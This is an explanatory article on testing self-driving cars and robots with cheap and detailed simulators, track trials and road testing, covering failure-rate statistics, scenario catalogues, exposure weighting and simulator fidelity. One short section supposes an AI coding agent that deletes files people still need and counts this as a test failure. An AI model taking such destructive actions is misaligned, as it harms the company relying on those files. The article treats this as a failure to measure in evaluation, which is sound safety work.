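# Combining cheap and costly simulators to test autonomous agents before release

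## Why no single test environment is enough

Developers of self-driving cars, delivery robots and other autonomous systems have to judge how safe a system is before they release it. They test it in computer simulations of varying detail, on closed tracks, and in supervised trials in real use. These test environments differ greatly in price and in fidelity, which is how closely they reproduce the conditions and outcomes of real use. A set of environments that a developer uses together under one budget is a simulator portfolio, a term that also covers tracks and roads.

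Serious failures of a good system are rare, so measuring how often they occur takes a very large number of runs. Only crude simulators are practical to run that many times, but they omit many of the things that cause failures.

### One braking function in four environments

Engineers have tested automatic emergency braking for pedestrians at every level of detail, which makes it a convenient example. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) uses a simple scenario, meaning a single test situation with its starting state, other actors and course of events. A car approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph from 55 metres away. A pedestrian at the edge of the street, 1.9 metres from the centre of the car's lane, starts crossing at one metre per second. If neither changes speed, the pedestrian passes the centre of the lane after about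 two seconds and the car arrives after about five. A collision therefore requires something else to go wrong, such as the pedestrian hesitating or the car's sensors misjudging the distance.

In a 2D simulator this scene is a few rectangles moving on a map. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator of roughly this kind that computes over a million steps per second. It reduces every road user to a box of fixed height, moves cars by a simple formula for steering and acceleration, and keeps visual detail low. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that driving in its simulator, Gigaflow, costs under $5 per million kilometres and runs at 360,000 times real time. Gigaflow was built to train driving software, and the software trained in it averaged over 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *What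 Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the work that did not reach that performance. Gigaflow has no camera and gives the software the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with a little noise, so its results don't show whether a camera would pick out a pedestrian in a dark coat.

A detailed simulator generates the camera images or laser-scanner readings that simpler ones omit, models the vehicle's dynamics more closely, and runs the car's complete software on the result. All of this takes time. CARLA, a widely used simulator of this type, runs slowly enough that *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* calls it less suitable for large-scale training of driving software. Copying a real street into a photorealistic simulation is slower still. *CARLA-GS* (2026) reports about two hours on one graphics card for a scene of 100 frames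 from three cameras.

A more detailed simulator is not necessarily more realistic. *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset* (2019) criticised CARLA's pedestrians at the time as unrealistic because they lacked ordinary behaviours such as stepping off the kerb and then changing their minds. Detailed simulators also disagree with one another. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested one pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, on a deliberately simple stretch of straight road. In PreScan, they found 229 scenarios in which the system failed to detect a pedestrian whom the vehicle hit or nearly hit. Only 78 of those were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, whereas 212 of the 236 unsafe scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC were also unsafe in PreScan. This asymmetry makes it hard to summarise the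 disagreement in a single correction factor.

Track tests use a real car with real brakes, but usually a dummy in place of a pedestrian. For its 2024 rule on emergency braking, the US road-safety agency NHTSA specified the dummy's size, posture, visual appearance and radar reflection. Tests on real hardware can still reveal behaviour that a simulator misses. Nguyen, Rahman and Morris (2022), in *Pedestrian Emergency Braking in Ten Weeks*, programmed a Lincoln sedan to stop five metres short of a pedestrian. In simulation it stopped at exactly five metres. The real car, travelling at about 18 mph, stopped roughly a metre closer, probably because its distance estimates from a single webcam were noisy. The same brake command also produced a different deceleration in the real car than in the model. Even this test was partly staged, with the webcam sticking out sideways from the roof so that the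 pedestrian could stand clear of the car.

Every track run needs a vehicle, a crew and time to reset the scene, so track tests include few runs. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) lists 44 runs with prototype cars from the PROSPECT project, covering nine types of encounter with pedestrians and cyclists. The cars avoided a collision in all 44 runs.

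Public roads are fully realistic, but testers can't control what happens on them or when dangerous encounters occur, and a failure puts real people at risk. Gathering enough evidence can also take a fleet years. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, reports that Google's test fleet, then 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009 and had 11 crashes. That was too little driving to tell whether the cars injured or killed people less often than human drivers do.

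### The error in counting failures

How much driving would be enough depends on what the tester wants to measure, which is normally a failure rate: the probability of a defined failure per run, mile or task, when scenarios occur as often as they do in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the version per scenario as an integral, which in slightly simpler notation is

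p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx

Here x is a scenario, I(x) is 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 otherwise, and f(x) is the exposure distribution, which describes how often each scenario occurs in real use. A braking system may fail every time a pedestrian hesitates at dusk, but this scenario adds little to p if it is rare enough.

Plain Monte Carlo estimation replaces the integral with a count. The tester draws n scenarios at random from the exposure distribution, runs the system in each, counts k failures and takes k/n as the estimate. On average this gives the right answer. To see how far a single estimate may stray, treat each run as a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability p. One toss has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the typical error, and dividing by p expresses it as a fraction of the rate itself:

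relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) for small p

The product np is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, and four give 50%. If the system fails once in a million runs, collecting a hundred failures takes about a hundred million runs. Zhao and colleagues give an illustrative case of 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, an estimated rate of 3.4%. The relative error is about 1/√17, or 24%, so the true rate could easily be 2% or 5%.

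### The rule of three and 275 million miles

If the test finds no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero and the formula is no use, but the tester can still calculate an upper bound. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a failure.

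The rule of three puts the upper limit on a failure rate at about 3/n after n runs without a failure, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. PROSPECT had 44 runs without a failure, so a failure rate of nearly 7% (3/44) remains possible. Even that limit makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because engineers chose the speeds and encounters instead of drawing them at random from traffic.

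Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths on the road. In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, all of which an autonomous fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. The report asks two harder questions as well, and repeats all three for milder outcomes:

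| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, given no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

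The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and would complete it without a death only one time in twenty. Even a fleet ten times safer would fail the test about one time in four. If one death occurs, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to roughly 435 million miles.

The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the paper by Zhao and colleagues, stated this condition while defending RAND's conclusion in a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Developers update their software all the time, and strictly speaking each update resets the mileage count to zero unless they can argue that the old miles still apply. Large commercial fleets can collect the mileage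 much faster than a hundred test cars, but only after the release that the evidence was supposed to justify.

At Gigaflow's price, a crude simulator could cover 275 million miles for about $2,200, while a detailed simulator that ran no faster than real time would need more than 1,250 years on one machine to cover the same distance at 25 mph. But the car's failure rate in the crude simulator is not its failure rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated estimate and a road estimate into the sampling error of the simulation, the sampling error of the road test, and the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the true failure rates in simulation and on the road. More runs shrink the sampling errors but not the bias. In the paper's illustrative case, 50,000 simulated scenarios narrow the estimated failure rate to between 2.7% and 3.0%, but that range describes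 failures in the simulator, and only the 500 road scenarios relate it to failures on the road.

The crude simulator's estimate is precise but has an unknown bias. Road testing avoids that bias, but its margin of error is too large to be useful. Combining the two can give a better estimate than either alone. One technique, control variates, uses a cheap measurement that correlates with a costly one to reduce the error of the costly estimate.

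### Finding failures, estimating rates and comparing versions

"Testing" covers at least three jobs, and a good method for one can be useless for another.

An engineer who wants to find and repair failures can ignore how often each scenario occurs in real use. Borg and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that steered the car and the pedestrian towards each other, and all 800 scenarios it produced across the two simulators ended in a collision or a near miss. The warning system missed the pedestrian in 58% of them, but this is not a failure rate, because the algorithm selected the scenarios for being dangerous. Some of the failures may also be spurious. Koren and colleagues warn that a crude simulator produces failures that come from its own inaccuracy rather than from the car. Repairing many faults also doesn't prove that a system has become much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of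 large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Estimating the failure rate differs from finding failures because it also depends on how often each case occurs. Plain Monte Carlo samples cases at their natural frequencies, but its relative error is about 1/√(np) for n runs and a small failure probability p. Importance sampling and splitting aim to estimate the same rate with far fewer runs. Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur, then weights the results to correct for this. Splitting calculates a small probability as the product of several larger ones.

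The rule of three misleads most easily when it is used to compare two versions of a system, such as before and after a software update. Suppose the old version completes 1,000 runs without failure and the new one completes 10,000. The upper bounds on their failure rates are 0.3% and 0.03%, so the new version looks ten times safer, but only because it was tested for ten times as many runs. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related objection that the rule is deliberately pessimistic and that comparing options with it can lead to incoherent assessments.

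A better comparison runs both versions on the same scenarios. The measured difference then depends only on the scenarios where the outcomes differ, and the random variation from choosing scenarios largely cancels. Suppose the old version fails in 1% of scenarios, and the update fixes a fifth of those failures and causes no new ones. If each version is tested on a separate random sample of n scenarios, the variance of the measured difference is about 1.8%/n. If both are tested on the same n scenarios, it is about 0.2%/n, so the same precision takes roughly a ninth of the runs. A simulator can replay a scenario exactly and a track can come close, but events on a public road, such as a pedestrian hesitating, will not recur in the same way.

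### The same choice for AI agents

Testers of general-purpose AI agents, which use language models to operate software tools, have a similar range of environments to choose from. Suppose a coding agent's job is to tidy a company's code, and it fails if it deletes files that someone still needs. The cheapest environment uses simulated tools, where a second language model writes the responses that real software would have given. A tester can invent a thousand companies this way, but an invented file system may contradict itself or accept a command that a real one would reject. An isolated container, or sealed-off software environment, has real files, commands and error messages, but lacks the colleagues, live data and access rights that make a deletion harmful. Limited real use, with a few willing customers and a person approving risky steps, includes these too, but results come slowly and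 the agent may do real damage. Developers can also use deployment simulation, which replays the opening of real past conversations with a new model. By the same arithmetic as before, a thousand tasks in the container without a failure still allow a failure rate of 0.3%, or 300 damaging deletions per 100,000 tasks, and that limit holds only if the test tasks resemble the ones customers will set.

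## Defining the scenarios, their frequencies and what counts as failure

A failure rate means little until the tester has decided where the system will operate, how often each situation arises there and which outcomes count as failures. Vehicle engineers have procedures for all three, but estimating the frequencies is the hardest for them.

### Writing down the operating domain

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions its developer designed it for. For a motorway driving system, these might be dry motorways in daylight at up to 130 km/h. Vehicle developers can set these conditions in advance, but developers of general-purpose AI agents mostly cannot. Engineers often describe the domain using six layers from the German research project PEGASUS: road geometry, road furniture and traffic rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information.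 *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) points out that such a description covers where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be able to do there. The paper adds a list of 21 behaviours, to which testers attach conditions and criteria. For example, a test might specify a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap.

A scenario description starts out in words, and testers have to turn it into numbers. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) calls mismatches between the words and the numbers a major source of gaps in specifications. If testers define "rain" by rainfall rate, for example, their tests may leave out a road that is still wet an hour after a shower.

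### A cut-in at three levels of detail

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of description that the field widely adopted. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, so that experts can discuss its hazards. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range, sometimes with a probability distribution. A concrete scenario fixes a value for every parameter, which a simulator or track crew needs to run a test.

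In a cut-in, a car in the next lane moves into the automated car's lane, just ahead of it. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) describes a cut-in with three parameters. Their ranges were derived from 63 hours of driving and chosen so that a driver would meet a cut-in outside the range only about once in 10 hours, or once in 100 hours. The last column adds one concrete case as an illustration.

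| Parameter | Range exceeded once in 10 hours | Range exceeded once in 100 hours | A concrete case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the cars | 3.14–120 m | 0.9–120 m | 20 m |
| Speed of the automated car | 0–50 m/s | 0–50 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Other car's speed divided by the automated car's | 0.7–2.0 | 0.1–2.0 | 0.8 |

In the concrete case the other car travels at 24 m/s, so the gap closes at 6 m/s. An attentive driver who takes 0.92 seconds to react has 14.5 metres left and needs to brake at only 1.2 m/s². If the gap is 8 metres instead of 20, the same driver has to brake at 7.3 m/s², more than the 6 m/s² that de Gelder and Op den Camp allow in their driver model. So a single logical scenario contains both trivial and hopeless cases, and the test result depends heavily on which the tester picks.

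The 2018 definitions left unclear whether a "concrete scenario" means the starting conditions or the whole course of events, as Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) note in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*. The values in the table fix only the start. The rest depends on how the automated car brakes, so two versions of its software can produce different courses of events from the same concrete scenario. Neurohr and colleagues also describe a fourth level, the abstract scenario, which states constraints that events must satisfy instead of listing parameter ranges. It suits city traffic, where a few ranges can't easily capture who yields to whom.

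Testers also have to decide which parameters to include. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) describes the cut-in with two parameters, the gap and the rate at which it changes. That makes the space easy to explore, but it treats a gap closing at 6 m/s the same in slow traffic and at motorway speed. Each added parameter makes the description more faithful but requires more data to estimate how often each combination occurs.

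### Where scenarios come from

Driving logs show how often different situations occur in ordinary traffic. De Gelder and Op den Camp's software tags each moment of a log with labels such as "changing lane" and "leading vehicle", then searches for the sequence of tags that makes up a cut-in. In 63 hours of driving data, it found 297 cut-ins, 1,300 cases of the car ahead braking and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle. All 20 drivers drove the same 50 km route in daylight and good weather, so the data include no cut-ins at night or in fog.

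Crash records contain the dangerous events that a log of this size misses. NHTSA sorted crashes into 37 types by what happened just beforehand. In a later national analysis cited by *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026), rear-end conflicts made up about 34% of the police-reported crashes studied, crossing paths 23% and lane changes 13%. But crash records leave out the similar encounters that ended harmlessly. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) likewise warns that NHTSA's crash reports for automated vehicles don't adjust for miles driven, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

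Experts can also derive scenarios from hazards. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) uses a formal hazard analysis to identify scenarios such as a child running into the road from between vehicles that hide the child. A language model then writes the simulator code. Of 200 scenarios it generated, 94.2% had correct syntax and 91.5% matched the description. This approach can cover accidents that have never happened, but it doesn't estimate how often the scenarios occur.

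### Fitting the exposure distribution

The exposure distribution has two parts. Counting gives the frequency of each class of scenario: 297 cut-ins in 63 hours is 4.71 an hour. The spread of parameter values within a class is harder to estimate, because crashes happen in extreme cases and the logs contain few of those. A common method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve over each observed case and averages the curves:

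f(x) = (1/(N hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here N is the number of observed cases xᵢ, d is the number of parameters, K is the bell curve and h is its width. The curves assign almost no probability to cases more extreme than any in the data unless they are wide.

The method used to fit a distribution to recorded scenarios can greatly change the estimated collision probability. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, fitted a four-parameter distribution to 2,916 cut-ins from drone footage of German motorways. They did this once with kernel density estimation and once with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns to reshape a simple bell curve into the distribution of the data. They then simulated the same driver model on cut-ins drawn from each fitted distribution. The estimated collision probability was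 roughly 40 times higher with the kernel method than with the flow. The flow fitted unseen cut-ins better overall, but the kernel method did as well or better on the most extreme ones, and nobody knows the true collision probability. The 10% sampling error that comes with a hundred observed failures is small compared with this 40-fold difference.

### Why a pass rate is not a failure rate

Zhao and colleagues write the overall failure rate as a weighted sum over logical scenarios:

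p = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of real encounters that belong to class i and pᵢ is the probability of failure within that class. De Gelder and Op den Camp's study supplies both numbers for a simulated attentive driver. The last two columns below describe two invented catalogues of test scenarios.

| Scenario class | Encounters per hour | Share of encounters | Collision probability | Share of catalogue A | Share of catalogue B |
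|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 69% | 0.078% | 10% | 10% |
| Cut-in | 4.71 | 16% | 0.206% | 80% | 10% |
| Approach to a slower vehicle | 4.63 | 15% | 0.0003% | 10% | 80% |
| **All classes together** | 29.9 | | **0.086%** by exposure | **0.173%** | **0.029%** |

The same driver fails in catalogue A at twice the exposure-weighted rate and in catalogue B at a third of it. A catalogue with equal numbers of each class would give 0.095%, which happens to be close to the right answer. These calculations assume that cases occur at their natural frequencies within each class, but people who compile catalogues usually prefer hard cases, which pushes the result further from the real rate.

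Weighting doesn't correct bad inputs, however. These figures imply a collision every 39 hours. American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every nearly 9,000 hours even at a steady 60 mph. Some real collisions go unreported, but the simple driver model and the kernel method's generous allowance for extreme cases probably explain much of the gap. The model may also underestimate some risks. Approaches to a slower or stationary vehicle account for over a quarter of two-vehicle crashes in the US but add almost nothing to the estimated collision rate, perhaps because the simulated driver never looks away from the road.

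### Measuring coverage

Many testers rely on coverage, meaning the share of the operating domain that their scenarios reach. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes four measures and applies them to more than 200,000 scenarios from the German drone footage. The first measure pairs each scenario class with each tag in a set, such as "truck" or "vehicle to the left", and checks whether the database holds at least n examples of every pair. With ten classes and 18 tags, the database scored 100% for n = 10 and less for large values of n.

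The other three measures show how fully the scenarios cover the moments in the recordings, the nearby vehicles, and each nearby vehicle at each moment. About 75% of moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, the car had no vehicle near it or none that fitted the ten classes. Adding a class called "no leading vehicle" would raise that share to 100% without any new recordings.

Chandra Shekar and Arab's coverage index can reach 100% even when most combinations of test conditions are untested. They divide five parameters, including the car's speed and the pedestrian's, into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins, which form 15,120 combinations. But the index counts the bins that the tests touch for each parameter separately. It was 100% after more than 1,000 runs, though nine well-chosen runs would have been enough because no parameter has more than nine bins. A second measure, limited to combinations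 that the researchers had identified as high-risk, was 87%.

Using a list of scenarios from an outside source makes it harder to leave out the ones the tests don't cover. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, use 95 types of conflict from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded people's everyday driving, and train a small model to label which of these conflicts appear in a vehicle's sensor data.

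### The statistical critique and the replies to it

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing, in which testers choose the situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road, lacks a statistical foundation. Testers can't determine the probability of a crash from full coverage, because it doesn't measure how often the untested cases occur or how often the system fails in them. Full coverage therefore can't justify stopping the tests.

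They also dispute that scenario-based testing always finds more of the faults that matter. Suppose a system's only fault affects 0.5% of cases in one of ten scenario classes, and the tester has 1,000 runs. Scenario-based testing that spreads the runs evenly puts 100 in the faulty class and has a 39% chance of exposing the fault. If that class makes up 1% of real encounters, 1,000 randomly sampled encounters have only a 5% chance of exposing it. If it makes up 40%, they have an 86% chance. Scenario-based testing is therefore better at finding faults in rare situations, but faults in common situations usually cause more of the harm, and random sampling is better at finding those.

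Scenario tests can estimate a failure rate if each class has a weight and a distribution within it, as Zhao and colleagues' own formula shows, so defenders of these tests can fairly blame catalogues that ignore exposure. But the estimate then depends on the exposure distribution, where two reasonable methods differed by a factor of 40.

A stronger reply is that some safety requirements apply to individual scenarios rather than to overall rates. Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp propose checking this one concrete scenario at a time. If a simulated skilled driver avoids the collision more often than not, the automated system should avoid it too. A system could have a lower overall collision rate than that driver and still break the rule by failing in cases that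 a person handles easily. Testers can find such failures directly by running chosen scenarios, but may miss them in an average over millions of miles.

### Probabilistic models of the operating domain

Two technical papers from 2026 try to supply the missing frequencies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the problem with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have obtained this figure by reweighting the results to match that ratio.

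Wiesbrock applies the same idea to automatic trains. The method starts from a structured list of everything that can appear in the domain, such as track types, curves, signals, weather and vehicles on crossings. This list divides the domain into classes, each with a probability. The modeller specifies only how common each feature is on its own and adds simple functions for the main dependencies, such as higher temperatures in summer. An algorithm computes the rest, because a full table of how every feature depends on every other would be unmanageable. Testers can then draw cases in realistic proportions and calculate how many they need for a given failure rate and confidence level, which gives them a statistical stopping rule.

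Ideally the modeller keeps subdividing classes until all cases in a class are equally likely to cause a failure. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly achievable in practice, but argues that a rough model is better than none. That seems right for average accuracy but is less reassuring for rare failures, which often come from unusual combinations. The dependencies that the modeller had to simplify affect how probable those combinations are.

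*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) instead uses data on 648 real crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars over 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. The model estimates each city's crash rate by combining its own record with data from elsewhere, giving more weight to cities with similar operating domains. A city's own record receives a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, so even this much driving is too little to estimate each city's rate separately. Jang calculates that the benefit of learning which cities are similar would become detectable only with about twelve cities.

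### What counts as failure

A concrete scenario becomes a test case when the tester adds criteria for passing and failing. A collision is the most obvious criterion for failure and the hardest to dispute. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys the alternatives, most of which measure how close the vehicle came to a collision. Minimum distance is the smallest gap during the run. Time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972, is the distance to an approaching object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the earlier cut-in, where the gap closes at 6 metres per second, time to collision starts at 3.3 seconds with the 20-metre gap and 1.3 seconds with the 8-metre gap. Time to brake, a related measure, is the time left before the driver must start braking to avoid a crash.

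None of these metrics measures harm. An object 10 metres away closing at 5 m/s and one 60 metres away closing at 30 m/s both have a time to collision of two seconds, but the second impact would carry 36 times the energy for the same mass. Some scores add the expected severity, and Chandra Shekar and Arab record the severity of collisions the car fails to avoid. Safety metrics alone can also reward bad driving, because a car that brakes sharply at every shadow may never hit anything in front of it. This is one reason Shinde and colleagues also specify comfort, legal compliance and efficiency.

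A yes-or-no criterion is enough for reporting a failure rate, but a graded score is much more useful for finding failures or estimating how often rare ones occur. De Gelder and Op den Camp ran 10,000 simulations of each of their three scenario classes and got 9 collisions when the car ahead braked, 24 in cut-ins and none in approaches to a slower vehicle. The collision count can't distinguish between the 10,000 runs in that last class, but the minimum time to collision ranks them by how close they came to a collision. A search algorithm can use that ranking to move towards undiscovered failures.

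The researchers used it for importance sampling, concentrating new runs around the cases with the lowest times to collision. For cut-ins, this reduced the standard error of the estimated collision probability from 0.049 to 0.0065 percentage points. Plain sampling would have needed about 560,000 runs to match that precision. For slower vehicles, the estimate was 2.6 collisions per million encounters, but the standard error was 2.1 per million.

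A graded score can also mislead if it ranks cases badly. De Gelder and colleagues consider time to collision suitable for cut-ins but warn that it may not suit other scenarios. When a child runs out from behind a parked van, for instance, time to collision can't be measured until the child is already in the road, so it is a poor measure of how close a harmless run came to an accident.

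## Choosing simulators and checking how far to trust them

Every simulator leaves something out, and the omission can hide a failure that would happen on the road or produce one that wouldn't. Hidden failures are more dangerous, but false ones also do harm, because engineers may change working software to get rid of them.

### What each simplification hides and invents

Crude simulators save much of their time by simplifying sensing. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's guidance on its rules for driverless vehicles, divides simulated radars and laser scanners into three levels. A low-fidelity model copies the list of nearby objects from the simulator, perhaps leaving out those out of view. A medium-fidelity model adds missed objects, false detections and the effects of weather. A high-fidelity model simulates the physical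 signal the sensor would receive and passes it to the car's own recognition software.

A low-fidelity model misses crashes that happen because the sensors don't detect a pedestrian in a dark coat. It can also produce crashes that wouldn't happen in reality. For example, if parked cars are modeled as solid boxes, a pedestrian behind one stays invisible until the last moment, whereas a real camera might have detected the person through the car's windows.

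Adding random misses doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a sensor takes ten readings a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian five times in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Real misses cluster, because a pedestrian in a dark coat, for example, is just as hard to detect a tenth of a second later. A medium-fidelity model with independent misses can therefore have the right average detection rate and still produce almost none of the dangerous long runs of misses.

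Simple vehicle physics causes similar errors. A simulator that always brakes at 8 m/s² stops a car from 54 km/h in 14 metres. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the real car needs 22.5 metres, so the simulator misses any collision with an obstacle between those distances. If the fixed value is too low, the simulator produces collisions that real brakes would prevent.

Contact is the hard part of simulating robots. Many simulators treat a gripper and the object it holds as rigid and describe the friction between them with a single number, so they miss a wet cup slowly sliding out of the fingers. They may also let two surfaces overlap slightly and then push them apart. If the push is too strong, the object flies out of a grip that would have held it on a real robot.

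Simulated road users often follow a script. If scripted drivers always give way, the simulator misses collisions with drivers who don't. If a scripted pedestrian never reacts to anything, the simulator may record an unrealistic collision when the pedestrian walks into the side of a car that has already stopped. Models that respond to the test car avoid the most unrealistic cases, but they usually reproduce ordinary driving better than the rare lapses that cause crashes.

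Simulators also advance time in steps, and a coarse step can miss a collision. Suppose a pedestrian walking at one metre per second is 5 cm short of clearing the car's path when the bumper arrives. The two overlap for a twentieth of a second, so a simulator that checks for contact every tenth of a second has an even chance of missing the collision. A coarse step can also cause false failures. If the software receives new information only once per step, it may react up to a tenth of a second late, and at 30 m/s the car travels three metres in that time. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend a convergence test, which means shortening the step until the results stop changing.

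### Replay, hardware in the loop and generated video

Log replay feeds recordings of real drives to a new version of the software. The sensor readings are real, so replay works well for testing whether the software recognises what is on the road. It works much less well for testing driving decisions, because the recorded surroundings can't respond to them. Engineers call testing without such responses open-loop testing.

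Suppose a recorded car was following 20 metres behind at the same speed, and the new software brakes at 3 m/s² where the old version kept going. The recorded car can't react, so it hits the test car after 3.7 seconds, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Replay can also hide failures for the same reason. A recorded driver who waited for the original car to pass will still wait when the new version goes more slowly and leaves a gap that a real driver might pull into.

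In closed-loop testing, the surroundings respond to the car. Testers can combine simulated surroundings with more or less of the real vehicle, as in this table, which draws on Ciuffo and colleagues' overview:

| Set-up | What is real | What is simulated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Software and recorded surroundings | Computer hardware | The surroundings don't respond |
| Software in the loop | Software | Computer hardware, vehicle and surroundings | Hides hardware faults and delays |
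| Hardware in the loop | Software and the hardware under test | Vehicle and surroundings | Usually runs no faster than real time |
| Vehicle in the loop | Software, hardware and vehicle | Surroundings | Often bypasses the sensors |

Software-in-the-loop simulation runs on ordinary computers, so developers can run thousands of copies at once. It won't show whether the car's own computer overheats and sends braking commands a fifth of a second late. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation can show this, but its results vary slightly from run to run, so testers have to repeat each scenario.

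In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car might brake on an empty track for a simulated pedestrian. The simulator typically sends the pedestrian's position straight to the driving software, so the test covers the real brakes and tyres but not the cameras.

Some developers train neural networks on driving footage to generate the camera images frame by frame in response to the car's steering and braking. These learned video simulators can look more convincing than computer graphics, and nobody has to build the streets by hand. But they often keep no explicit record of where everything is, so a tester may have to judge from the images whether the car hit anything. The tester could miss a collision because a pedestrian fades away just before impact, or record a false one because a pedestrian appears from nowhere. Ordinary footage also contains few crashes for the network to learn from.

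Ciuffo and colleagues give their lowest maturity grade to purely empirical models, which fit data without reproducing the underlying physics, because such models are unreliable outside the range of that data. A learned video simulator would rank near the bottom by that standard, even if its images look realistic.

### How much detail to pay for

Malayjerdi, Kaljavesi and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-based Validation for Autonomous Vehicles with Different Fidelity Levels*, compared levels of simulation fidelity for a self-driving shuttle already in operation. They defined a range of scenarios and ran 15,000 simulations. They assessed the shuttle's safety and tried to improve its performance at each level of fidelity, then checked the improvements in highly realistic simulations.

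The low-fidelity simulations were faster and took less effort, but they missed details that caused errors in the more realistic ones. Improvements made at low fidelity also carried over poorly, which is more worrying for developers who tune software in a low-fidelity simulator. If the simulator supplies perfect object positions, for example, tuning may favour late braking because it never leads to a crash there.

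The comparison was between simulators, so it shows that the levels disagree but not how closely the most realistic one matches the real shuttle.

A sensible approach is to choose the cheapest simulator that reproduces the suspected cause of failure. A simulator that gives the software only a list of objects may be enough to test whether it leaves too small a gap after another vehicle cuts in. Testing how the software handles low sun requires realistic camera images, and testing whether it sends braking commands too late requires running it on the car's own computer. Ciuffo and colleagues likewise recommend the most detailed sensor models wherever a test depends heavily on perception.

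### Checking a simulator against a test track

To validate a simulator, testers first choose the quantity it has to get right and the largest acceptable error. For emergency braking, they might require the simulated gap between the vehicle and the pedestrian to be within half a metre of the real one. They then run matching scenarios in the simulator and on the track, compare the trajectories and the pass-or-fail verdicts, and record the conditions in which the simulator is accurate enough.

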